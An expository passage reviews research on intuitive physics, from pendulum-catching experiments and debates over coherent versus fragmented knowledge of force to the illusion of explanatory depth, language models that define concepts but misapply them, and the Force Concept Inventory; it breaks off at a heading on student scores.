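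The screen hid the ball as it fell, so the students couldn't track it as an outfielder does. They learned only whether it had landed in the bucket, and the researchers found no sign that this feedback helped the students improve.

A model based on Newton's laws, with added uncertainty, closely matched the average responses, with correlations of 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing. It also reproduced many of the students' errors. The students tended to put the bucket too near the centre of the screen when catching and to overshoot it when releasing, as the model predicts for someone who knows the right physics but is unsure of the details. Models based on impetus or other false rules did worse.

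The Newtonian model best described the catching and releasing of 24 of the 32 students. A false rule best described that of the other eight, but none of them drew paths that matched that rule. Only 7 students drew paths even roughly consistent with correct physics. The drawings also varied much more from person to person than the catches did.

To test whether the still diagrams had caused the errors, Smith and colleagues asked 67 other students to draw the path on a screen, after about half of them had seen the pendulum swing. Seeing the motion changed some of the drawings but did not make them more accurate. If the cord breaks at the top of the swing, the ball is momentarily at rest and should drop straight down. Of the students who saw only a still image, 24% drew this correctly, compared with 6% of those who saw the motion. Seeing the pendulum move seems to have led some students to think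 the ball still had sideways speed.

Smith and colleagues suggest that which system of knowledge people use depends partly on how precise the answer has to be. A bucket in slightly the wrong place misses the ball, so simulating the ball's path is worth the effort. A drawing may only need to show roughly which way the ball goes, so a verbal rule such as "it moves right and gravity pulls it down" is enough. They have not yet tested this by asking people for more precise drawings.

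They also consider whether people have only one system and read it less accurately when drawing, which would explain why the drawings varied so much. They doubt this mainly because people give the same kinds of wrong explanation without drawing anything, so the errors don't seem to come from drawing alone. The question remains open, partly because each student made only four drawings but hundreds of catches and releases. The students also used a mouse, and catching a real ball by hand may rely on yet another system.

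Even so, a habit of tracking the ball does not easily explain how students succeeded when its fall was hidden. To place the bucket well, they had to combine the ball's position and velocity at the cut with the effect of gravity, across many release points and three heights. Their success is good evidence that they had some internal model of how the ball would move, whether they stepped through its flight or found the landing point another way. They may have used a different model for their drawings, so a wrong drawing is weak evidence that a person lacks a model of motion, just as a good catch is weak evidence that they could explain it.

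## Is everyday physics knowledge one theory or many pieces?

The students who caught the pendulum's ball and then drew its path wrongly seem to have used different knowledge for the two tasks. Psychologists disagree about how people organise the beliefs behind the drawings. Someone who draws a curved path for a ball and a straight one for water from a hose might hold a false theory of motion and not think to apply it to hoses. Or they might hold many small ideas, and the two problems bring different ones to mind. Neither side concludes from the inconsistency that people know nothing about motion. They disagree about how many ideas people have, how widely each applies and how the ideas fit together.

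### Three accounts

McCloskey's account is the simplest. He holds that people have one theory, in which a moving object carries an impetus that fades, so students arrive in physics class with a rival to Newton's theory. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, point out that a few sentences are enough to describe such a theory. A person with 30 separate ways of thinking about motion would not have a theory of it. The three also say that a theory has to cover many cases, so nobody has a scientific theory of one glass slipping off one table.

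The psychologist Stella Vosniadou proposes a looser structure, which she calls a framework theory. Ioannides and Vosniadou, in *The Changing Meanings of Force*, describe it as a set of basic assumptions that children form from everyday observation and their culture. Children assume, for example, that unsupported objects fall, that motion needs an explanation but rest does not, and that force, heat and weight are properties of objects. These assumptions limit which explanations make sense to a child. A child who thinks of the Earth as an ordinary object, with a fixed up and down, may explain night by saying the sun goes behind the mountains. Teachers can change that explanation more easily than the assumptions behind it. Children don't know they have a framework theory, and they don't test it as a scientist would.

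Vosniadou distinguishes between initial ideas, which children form before science teaching, and synthetic ideas, which combine the teaching with what they already believed. A child may at first think that a thrown stone carries a force from the thrower's hand. After lessons on gravity, the same child may correctly think that gravity pulls on it but still mistakenly believe that the stone carries a force from the hand.

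Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, set out a third account, called knowledge in pieces, in 1988 and 1993. In his view, naive physics consists largely of hundreds or thousands of small elements, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One of them is "more effort gives more result". A few sentences can't describe the whole collection, because it has so many elements and they develop fairly independently. He thinks McCloskey's impetus theory is really a set of about half a dozen p-prims that sometimes work together on one kind of problem.

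### How p-prims work

A p-prim, or phenomenological primitive, begins as a pattern in ordinary experience. A child sees that pushing a toy car harder makes it go further, or that pedaling harder makes a bicycle speed up, and comes to expect that more effort gives a bigger result. These patterns are called "phenomenological" because people easily see them in events, and "primitive" because each comes to mind as a whole and people feel no need to explain it further.

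diSessa uses the term "cueing" for the way features of a situation bring a p-prim to mind. If a cyclist suddenly pulls ahead of you, you may look for signs of extra effort and be satisfied once you see her pedalling harder. You don't have to deduce anything from a general theory of motion.

Some p-prims come to mind more readily than others in a given situation, and some hold up better on further thought. diSessa (1993) treats both as kinds of priority. A p-prim's priority in a kind of situation rises when its expectations there keep coming true and falls when they don't. People sort out these priorities case by case, so two situations with the same physics may cue different p-prims.

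A 1989 teaching experiment by Brown and Clement, which diSessa and colleagues cite, shows how cueing can change. Most beginners deny that a table pushes up on a book, although they accept that a compressed spring pushes back. Brown and Clement found that about 20 minutes of teaching could get students to see hard surfaces as springy too, and that the change lasted. The students already had the idea of springiness and learned to apply it more widely.

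### The coin toss under both accounts

Many students draw an upward force on a coin that is rising after a toss. According to McCloskey, they reason from a general belief that setting an object in motion gives it an impetus. In their view, the coin slows down because the impetus from the hand fades. The theory needs another assumption to explain why the coin then falls, such as that gravity takes over once the impetus is too weak.

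A student who has no such theory could reach the same drawing through a series of p-prims:

1. The hand pushes the coin and the coin goes up. This cues the idea that things move the way something pushes them.
2. The coin slows down. This cues the idea that effects die away, as the sound of a bell does.
3. The coin stops for an instant at the top. This cues the idea of balance, which needs two equal and opposite influences. Gravity is one of them, so the student supplies an upward force as the other.
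4. The coin falls. This cues the idea that a stronger influence overcomes a weaker one.

Both accounts can explain the upward arrow in the drawing, but they differ on whether a student's explanation should change with the question. A student with an impetus theory should put an upward force on the rising coin whether the interviewer asks why it slows down or why it stops at the top. A student who relies on p-prims might explain the slowing by gravity alone, and add an upward force only when the question about the top cues the idea of balance. diSessa and colleagues mention a student, J, who switched between one force and two while explaining a toss, but we can't tell from one student how common such switching is.

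The accounts may also differ about a dropped coin. If people think every moving object carries a force of its own, they should say a falling coin has one. diSessa reported in 1988 that people don't use the impetus idea here and just say the coin's weight makes it fall. But Ioannides and Vosniadou found many children who thought a falling object gains a force. They suggest that age may explain the difference, because diSessa's subjects were over ten and their own older pupils also mentioned gravity.

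In 1987, Michael Ranney found clearer evidence against a single general theory. He asked people to predict the path of a ball released from a pendulum and the path of a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. Only 20% gave matching predictions. This might be because people expect an acrobat to push off, which a ball can't do. But even when people said the two situations were fundamentally similar, the paths they drew matched only 31% of the time.

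### What Greek children meant by "force"

Ioannides and Vosniadou tested children's consistency directly in 2002. They interviewed 105 children at one school in Thessaloniki, 15 from kindergarten and 30 each from the fourth, sixth and ninth grades. The average age ranged from about 5 in the youngest group to nearly 15 in the oldest. Each child looked at drawings of objects such as stones and balloons and answered 27 questions, most in the form "Is there a force on the stone? Why?" The objects were resting on the ground, standing on a hill, staying still while a person pushed them, falling, or flying through the air after a throw. In seven questions, the children compared two cases.

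The researchers sorted each child's answers and reasons into categories. For each of four meanings of "force", they also worked out how a child who always used that meaning would answer, and looked for children who fitted one of these patterns. Many children fitted none of them, so the researchers added combinations of meanings.

| Meaning of "force" | What the child thinks | Type | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
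| Internal | Objects have force because they are big or heavy. | Initial | 11 |
| Internal, affected by movement | Big or heavy objects have force, but less of it if they are moving or unstable. | Initial | 4 |
| Internal and acquired | Big or heavy objects have force, and gain more when they move. | Initial | 24 |
| Acquired | Only moving objects have force, and they lose it when they stop. | Initial | 18 |
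| Acquired and push/pull | Moving objects have force, and a person who pushes an object exerts a force even if it stays still. | Synthetic | 15 |
| Push/pull | There is a force only while someone pushes the object. | Synthetic | 1 |
| Gravity and other | Gravity acts on objects, and so do other forces, such as one from the thrower's hand. | Synthetic | 20 |
| Mixed | The answers fit no single pattern. | None | 12 |

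On this count, 93 of the 105 children (88.6%) were consistent. The meanings also changed with age in an orderly way. Nearly half of the kindergarten children gave purely internal answers. Acquired force was the most common meaning in sixth grade, and just over half of the ninth-graders combined gravity with other forces.

This is strong evidence that the children weren't answering at random, but the coding rules allowed a lot of variety within a category. Two fourth-graders, Anna and Michael, both fitted "internal and acquired", though Anna said that a stone on a pointed hilltop had no force because it was unstable, while Michael said it had more force than a stable stone because it might fall. The "gravity and other" category included five different versions.

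The rules also counted children as consistent if they used one idea for resting objects and another for moving ones. In the first section's terms, such a child may have a fragmented world model. Ioannides and Vosniadou themselves see a conflict in the combined meaning "internal and acquired". If an object's internal force resists movement, an object that someone managed to throw should have little of it. They suggest that children may give up the combined meaning when they notice this conflict.

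### The American study

diSessa and colleagues repeated the study with 30 American children and teenagers. Nine were in preschool, nine in elementary school, six in middle school and six in high school. The researchers reduced the questions to ten sets. Each set showed two situations, asked whether there was a force in each, and asked for a comparison. The interviewers alternated between the word "force" and the words "push or pull".

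The coding recorded whether the child saw a force, where it came from and which force was larger. It left out the children's explanations, which were often vague. This omission should have made the children look more consistent, because they had fewer ways to contradict a pattern.

Only 5 of the 30 participants fitted one of the Greek meanings on all ten sets. The preschoolers' answers were hard to code, and some were fanciful, such as that little lobsters caused the forces. With the preschoolers excluded and two mismatches allowed, 10 of the remaining 21 participants fitted a meaning, nine of them under "gravity and other", the loosest category.

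The size of the gap surprised the researchers, so they looked for a cause. Children changed their answers about as often when they heard the same wording twice as when "push or pull" replaced "force". Leaving out the comparisons the Greek study had not used made almost no difference either.

The American children might also have shared meanings that nobody had thought of. To check, the researchers compared the answers of every pair of children, counting a pair as a match if they differed on no more than two sets. They found 11 matches. If 27 of the 30 children had each held one of seven meanings, there would have been at least 39. Random answers would have produced almost none. The researchers estimated that the children had about 15 to 20 different patterns of answers.

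Fourteen further questions used real objects. One compared a ball circling on the end of a string with a ball circling inside a tube. Under Newton's laws the two cases are alike, because something has to push or pull the ball inward in both. diSessa expected the string to seem more like something that pulls the ball, and the tube like something that only guides it. Of the 18 school-age children who answered, 12 said the forces were different. Those who said which force was larger all chose the string.

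Another question used a yo-yo with its string coming off the bottom of the axle. If you gently pull the string to the right, the yo-yo rolls right, because it turns about the point where it touches the table and the string pulls above that point. But it looks as though the string should unwind and the yo-yo should roll left. All six high school students got this wrong, but only three of eight preschoolers did. Yet every child who was asked about a block said it would move the way you push it. diSessa and colleagues suggest that older children know more about spinning things, so the yo-yo cues the idea that a pull makes a round object spin.

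A researcher with hundreds of p-prims to choose from could explain almost any inconsistency afterwards. The string and yo-yo results are more persuasive because diSessa had published both expectations in 1993. They suggest that a child who looks consistent on one set of questions may not look consistent on a wider set. They do not show that the Greek children were inconsistent, since those children never answered the string and yo-yo questions.

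### Coding, language and schools

Both teams suspected that language might explain part of the gap. The Greek word for force, *dynamis*, also means strength or power, so a child who says a big stone has *dynamis* may just mean it is strong. The coding rules were another possible cause.

Douglas Clark and colleagues examined both possibilities by taking the ten question sets to other countries and applying both teams' rules to the same interviews. In a 2009 study of 32 Turkish students, consistency was between the Greek and American levels and closer to the American. A 2011 study of 201 students in Mexico, China, the Philippines, Turkey and the United States found differences between countries. Neither study found that the coding rules could explain the original gap.

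*Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark, Menekse and colleagues, 2013) compared 78 students from two Turkish cities. About 10% fitted one meaning on all ten sets, and about 55% did so on at least eight. These overall figures were similar under both sets of rules.

The choice of rules still affected the results for some groups. Of seven high school students who specialised in social sciences, four were consistent on at least eight sets under the Greek rules, but only one was under the American rules. Seven of the eight who specialised in science and mathematics were consistent under either. Under the Greek rules, the share of consistent students rose from 27% in preschool to 74% in high school, but the differences between age groups were not statistically significant under the American rules. Clark and colleagues warn that some of the apparent rise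 may come from the "gravity and other" category, which is more common among older students and can cover several different ideas.

Students in the two Turkish cities did not differ significantly, although students at different American schools had differed in earlier studies. Turkey has a single national curriculum and the United States does not, so Clark and colleagues infer that schooling probably explains much of the variation among American schools. Two cities are limited evidence for this, and the samples were too small to detect minor differences. Robertson and colleagues' pendulum results also varied widely between American courses.

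Schooling is a less likely explanation for differences among the youngest children, because schools had had little chance to influence them. Those in Mexico, China and the Philippines were more consistent than those in Turkey and the United States. Clark and colleagues think language and culture may matter more at that age. They also recommend asking children where a thrown stone will go and why, so that the answers depend less on what a child thinks the word "force" means.

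### Explanations built on the spot

Someone who consults a general theory should treat problems with the same physics alike. Three of Cooke and Breedin's four problems share the same physics, since each combines steady motion in one direction with acceleration in another. In these problems, a ball rolls off a cliff, a ball comes loose at the bottom of a pendulum's swing, and a drifting rocket fires its engine sideways. But even irrelevant changes within a single problem affected people's answers, so Cooke and Breedin concluded that people build their explanations on the spot.

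This conclusion fits knowledge in pieces well. A person could have a stable store of p-prims and still build a new explanation for each problem. But the experiments don't show that the stored knowledge consists of p-prims, since people might also build explanations from memories of particular events. Half of the people tested had taken a college physics course with laboratory work, so some of them could also have drawn on formal physics. Ranney criticised the study's methods, although diSessa and colleagues say he did not particularly question its conclusions.

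People may seem more consistent when they explain physical events than when they predict them. In 1992, Anderson and colleagues varied features such as an object's mass and speed, and found that students' predictions changed with the situation but their explanations were fairly consistent. This may help explain why McCloskey, who relied on long interviews, found the same theory in nearly everyone.

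### What "coherent" means

Part of the disagreement comes from the words "coherent" and "fragmented", which diSessa and colleagues argue are not well defined. Suppose Alice has many ideas about motion that fit together as tightly as the theorems of geometry, while Ben has only a few, connected by loose analogies. Whose knowledge is more coherent depends on whether we count the ideas or judge how tightly they are connected.

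They propose replacing the single question with more specific ones. Some concern the range of contexts in which a person uses an idea, which they call contextuality:

- How many ideas does the person use across a given set of situations?
- Do two ideas ever apply to the same situation and give conflicting predictions?
- Does the person have a principled reason for using one idea here and another there?
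- Does the same situation bring the same idea to mind next time?

Other questions concern relational structure, meaning how the ideas relate to each other. One idea might follow logically from another, or merely resemble it. The force interviews provide little evidence about this, because they mostly record whether a child thinks a force is present and how big the child thinks it is.

Even counting contexts is difficult, because people don't always group situations the way physicists do. Some of the American preschoolers thought a block's colour affected the forces on it, so they saw a difference between situations that the researchers considered identical. People also group cases that physicists separate. Someone may think that a set of scales and a person's karma can both be out of balance, but a physicist's idea of balance covers only the scales. If researchers use physics to decide which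 cases are the same, they will find people inconsistent wherever people make a distinction that physicists do not. One such distinction, between moving and being carried, may explain the wrong answers to the bomb problem.

diSessa and colleagues also want researchers to be more precise about what a belief about force includes. It might cover where forces exist, how large they are, what sort of thing they are, how they combine and what they cause. The Greek study dealt mainly with where forces exist. In the American study, 11 of 20 school-age children said that there was a force in or around a ringing bell. Most of them called it vibration, and several thought that it travelled outward by itself, which none of the Greek meanings covers. One middle school student fitted "gravity and other" but thought that two equal pushes at right angles would cancel each other out. A person can therefore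 be consistent about where forces exist and still hold a mistaken or unsettled view of how they combine.

### What researchers now agree on

The two main accounts have moved closer since 2004. Clark and colleagues say both now predict a mixture of coherence and fragmentation, and Vosniadou listed several shared features in 2013. She and Irini Skopeliti describe a framework theory as a "very skeletal structure" that lets explanations vary with the situation. diSessa holds that individual p-prims are stable and that some apply very widely, and he never claimed that naive physics was a random jumble.

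Researchers still disagree about which elements most influence the others and about the way stable patterns of explanation form and change. David Brown and David Hammer suggest that many small elements can interact to produce a pattern stable in one kind of situation. On that view, a student could give the same impetus explanation for every tossed coin without having a general theory of motion. Vosniadou gives a larger role to background assumptions that limit which explanations a child can form.

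The answer may also depend on the subject. diSessa and colleagues developed their account for mechanics, where people have a lot of everyday experience, and accept that it may not apply to children's ideas about the shape of the Earth. In a 1997 study of evolutionary biology that used Vosniadou's methods, about 80% of the people interviewed used one explanatory framework consistently. In the studies of force, the Greek children are the exception, and their consistency is hard to interpret because researchers disagree about how many different ideas a single "meaning" can include.

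## Do people and models understand less than they seem to?

Psychologists usually study naive physics by asking people what will happen, or why. Some have also asked people how well they understand something before and after trying to explain it, and people often find that they understand less than they thought. Using a different kind of test, AI researchers have found a similar but distinct gap in language models, which can define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

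### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested beliefs like this one. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. People learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
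3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work, showing how each step causes the next.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism. For a lock, such a question might ask how someone could pick it.
5. They read an expert's explanation, then rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The effect depended on the kind of knowledge, so general overconfidence doesn't seem to account for it. Ratings fell much less for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots. There was no illusion for procedures, such as how to cook pasta.

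Later studies have also found the effect. Mills and Keil (2004) found it in second and fourth graders who explained mechanical devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 people.

People may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but probably wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People may make a similar mistake about natural phenomena. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, they wrongly assume that understanding what they can observe means they also understand the underlying mechanism.

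*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. For example, people have given themselves lower ratings for speedometers after explaining helicopters or zips. The usual explanation for the drop is that people discover gaps in their knowledge as they write, but they can't have discovered gaps in their knowledge of speedometers that way. They may have become less confident in general, or decided that "understanding" requires more than they had assumed. A lower rating is therefore an uncertain measure of how little someone knows.

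### Drawing a bicycle

Rebecca Lawson tested people's knowledge more directly in *The science of cycology* (2006). She gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She also asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a bicycle. The most common of these in the drawings was running the chain round both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

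| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one multiple-choice error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, no hint | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts, with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts, no hint | 68 | 9% | 13% |

Most non-experts rarely or never cycled, but almost all had learned how. The hint did not help. The second group did worse than the first largely because it contained more women. Women made more errors than men in each group for which Lawson compared the sexes. In the first group, 65% of the women and 22% of the men made a drawing error. Differences in cycling experience did not fully explain the gap between the sexes.

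The non-experts who could see a bicycle did about as well as the experts, so the task was not too hard. Lawson suggests that people may store few details about everyday objects because they can usually just look at them.

Her non-experts hardly changed their ratings of their own knowledge. The average fell from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second, and neither drop was statistically significant. People who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors, but the relationship was modest.

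Someone who draws the chain round both wheels may still ride well. To set off, a rider needs to know that pushing the top pedal forward and down moves the bicycle, but not how the chain carries that push to the back wheel. The drawings are good evidence that many people lack a detailed model of the mechanism, but they provide little evidence about what people know of a bicycle's behavior when they ride it.

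### Failing to explain and failing to apply

Rozenblit and Keil found a gap between how well people think they can explain something and how well they actually can. On the tube problem, a person with this gap would feel sure they could explain the ball's path, then run out of things to say. The test used on language models starts with a correct explanation and checks whether the model can apply it. A model that fails this test would explain that no horizontal force acts on the ball after it leaves the tube, then draw a curved path.

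Overestimating one's knowledge and failing to apply it are separate problems, and neither implies the other. A person could be modest about what they know and still fail to apply it. Lawson's riders had a third problem, since they could use a bicycle but could not explain how it works. The illusion of explanatory depth is therefore not evidence that people share models' failure to apply what they know.

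### Keystone sets and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when a test written for people can also show that a language model understands a concept. They argue that an exam can test people's understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake each time, so a few questions are enough to reveal it.

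Their framework makes this precise with three definitions:

- An interpretation of a concept is a function that labels every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation is correct.
- A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly.
- A potemkin is a case that a model gets wrong although it has answered the whole keystone set correctly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

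Suppose a concept covers 20 yes-or-no questions about balls leaving tubes, which allow 2²⁰ patterns of answers, or just over a million. Suppose also that people only ever give three of these patterns: a straight path every time, a curve every time, or a curve only for spiral tubes. A single question about a spiral tube is then a keystone set, because only people with the correct interpretation will answer it correctly. If a language model could have any of the million patterns, you would have to ask it all 20 questions to know that it had the correct one.

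Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone set is a valid test for models if models and people can interpret a concept in the same ways. This condition is stricter than necessary. A model could misunderstand a concept in a way no person does, and the test would still detect this if the model got a keystone question wrong. The test is misleading only when a model misunderstands the concept but answers every keystone question correctly. The Force Concept Inventory (FCI), a multiple-choice physics test whose wrong options come from common student beliefs, depends on the same reasoning.

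### What the models got wrong

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. None of the concepts came from physics, and newer models have since replaced all seven. The keystone for each concept was its definition, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions correct.

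Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly. The potemkin rate measures how often it failed.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating | Write an analogy about friendship that uses a given word | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 0.40 | 40% |

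The first rate is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to give guessing a rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models classified more than 70% of the examples correctly.

The averages also hide large differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory. Gemini's result is based on at most nine answers, because each model produced only one example per concept.

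### Wrong, or inconsistent?

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own output and asked whether it was an example of the concept. Their score is twice the share of cases in which a model's answer contradicted its earlier output, so 0 means no contradictions and 1 is as bad as guessing.

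The average was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, yet its potemkin rates were between 0.39 and 0.52. In the first section's terms, DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a coherent but wrong model of the concepts than a fragmented one. The comparison is rough, though, because the models made up their own examples for the consistency test and may have chosen easy ones.

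A model can also contradict itself when it is better at recognising examples of a concept than at producing them. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Its failure to produce a rhyme therefore doesn't show that it had no concept of rhyme, since it could apply the concept when checking the poem.

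A second, automated test started from questions in a standard benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded versions of the answers in which it had deliberately made a mistake. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then rejected that answer when grading it. The average rate was 0.62, again on a scale where guessing equals 1, so about 31% of the grades were not as expected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. This assumes that every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding, but some could be careless slips.

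### Can people use what they can define?

The argument depends on the premise that a person who can define a concept can use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats this premise when it describes models that fail "in ways that no human who can give the definition would". But Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test a comparison group of people on their tasks. They relied on selected examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, people who understand the concept would not make.

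Their judgement is convincing for rhymes and haikus, but less so for some of the game theory, where a student could easily know the definition and still get the answer wrong. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, the players choose their actions at random, with probabilities that neither can improve on. One task asked for a game in which player A picks the first of two actions with a set probability, such as 0.3. Surprisingly, this probability depends on player B's payoffs, because B has to be indifferent between their own two actions. If B's first action gives B 7 more than the second when A picks action one, it has to give B 3 less when A picks action two, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3.

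Physics studies also suggest that some people can define a concept but fail to apply it. Many of Clement's students got the coin toss wrong even after lessons in mechanics, and one of Donley and Ashcraft's physics faculty members, who could presumably have stated the law of inertia, got the spiral tube wrong. These studies were not designed to compare how well the same people define and apply a concept, so they don't show how common the gap is.

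Learning the correct explanation doesn't necessarily remove the old one. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, report that people who hold scientific explanations of natural phenomena also hold folk explanations, and that the two sometimes compete. A person might therefore give the scientific explanation when asked for a definition but use the folk one to solve a problem.

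If some people can define inertia and still misapply it, then the definition of inertia is not a keystone, and a model that does the same is making a mistake people also make, which doesn't count as a potemkin. To find out whether a definition is a keystone, researchers have to test it on people, one concept at a time.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition may not be enough, since we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we see the student apply it a few times. So they simulated stricter keystone sets, which added correct answers to several classification questions, and found that models did only modestly better on further questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly. That standard is demanding, because a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right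 only about 35% of the time.

The length of a keystone set depends on how people reason about physics, which psychologists dispute. If McCloskey is right that most people share one impetus theory, a short set could detect it. If diSessa is right that people draw on many small ideas, there may be far more human interpretations, and the set would have to be longer. The variety of answers in diSessa's American study suggests the second view. The framework also gives each person one fixed label for each statement, so it can't represent someone who answers the same question differently when drawing a path than when choosing one.

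### Why defining may be easier for a model

A model's training text contains many versions of a definition, from textbooks, encyclopaedias and lecture notes, but it may contain nothing like a new example that meets unusual constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode text written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is.

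*CNeo-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap with newly coined Chinese expressions. Models could often describe what an expression meant but not recover its original form. The benchmark's failure rate is the share of correctly described expressions that a model fails to restore. Like the potemkin rate, it counts failures only where the explanation was correct. One proposed reason for the gap is that training text contains few examples of restoring such expressions.

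Training text may also make models' explanations sound more assured than learners' explanations. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had models imitate novices solving problems. The models' reasoning was more coherent and wordier than that of real learners, who hesitate and leave things unresolved. The proposed explanation is that models learn from polished solutions written by experts. A smooth explanation may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student.

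### Can the gap be closed?

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) looks at how models reason about what other people know. For example, a model could correctly answer that a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of sour milk doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will put it back. One Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this knowledge. Across the models tested on the same benchmark, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points.

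Extra help in the prompt and further training each recovered some of the lost accuracy. If a model improves with help in the prompt alone, it probably already had some ability that the original test didn't reveal. Improvement after further training is harder to interpret, because the training could have taught the model something new.

The closest test in physics comes from *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read everyday descriptions of events in an imaginary world and worked out the rules behind them. In new sessions, it restated its rules in a usable form, applied them to new situations and reviewed its own work. Because the worlds followed unfamiliar laws or an outdated theory, a model could not succeed just by recalling standard physics.

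One of the three worlds followed the law *F* = *mv*, in which a force gives an object a velocity instead of an acceleration. Another followed Aristotle's mechanics. In each of these two worlds, the models passed all the required stages in 6 of 15 runs. The third, Decay World, had invented laws in four areas of physics, and the models did not pass all the required stages in any of 15 runs. There they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount, because they reverted to standard physics.

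The simpler *F* = *mv* world shows how such a slip can happen. If you push a 2-kilogram box from rest with a force of 6 newtons, it moves at a steady 3 metres per second for as long as you push. If you push for twice as long, it goes twice as far. Under Newton's laws, without friction, it would go four times as far. The box goes further under both laws, so a model that used the wrong one would still correctly predict that a longer push moves the box further.

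In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one of these errors, the model also found none when it reviewed its own work. The study is small, with 15 runs in each world, and its task is harder than applying a textbook definition. But it shows that models in 2026 could still state a physical rule and fail to use it. They fell back on the laws they had encountered most often, much as a student who has learned Newton's laws may fall back on the idea of impetus.

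## What does a Force Concept Inventory score show?

*Force concept inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), a test for teachers to check whether students had replaced their everyday beliefs about force with Newton's laws. Today's version has 30 questions with five options each and requires no calculation. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 6 right.

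Language models now often score higher on the Force Concept Inventory than students who have just taken a physics course. Whether they understand more depends on what the test measures in models and in students.

### How the test works

In the 1980s, Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun gave students a test with open questions, then used their most common mistakes as the wrong options, or distractors, in a multiple-choice version. The FCI reuses about half of that test. Its questions cover six topics: the description of motion, each of Newton's three laws, how forces add up, and kinds of force.

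Teachers reuse the questions, so researchers try not to publish them. The following example is adapted from one of them. A man pushes a fridge across a level floor at a steady speed, then starts pushing twice as hard. What happens to the fridge's speed?

While the fridge moves at a steady speed, the push and friction are equal. Suppose each is 100 newtons and the fridge has a mass of 50 kilograms. If the man doubles his push to 200 newtons, friction stays at about 100, because friction between solid surfaces hardly depends on speed. The net force is then about 100 newtons, so the fridge accelerates at about 2 metres per second squared for as long as he keeps pushing that hard. Each wrong option matches a different mistaken belief.

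| Wrong option | Belief that would lead someone to choose it |
|---|---|
| The speed doubles and then stays the same. | Speed is proportional to force. |
| The fridge moves at a higher steady speed, not necessarily double. | The speed depends on how far the push exceeds the resistance. |
| The fridge moves at a higher steady speed for a while, then speeds up. | A push takes time to build up an object's impetus. |
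| The fridge speeds up for a while, then moves at a steady speed. | A constant force can only bring an object up to a certain speed. |

### Student scores and normalised gain

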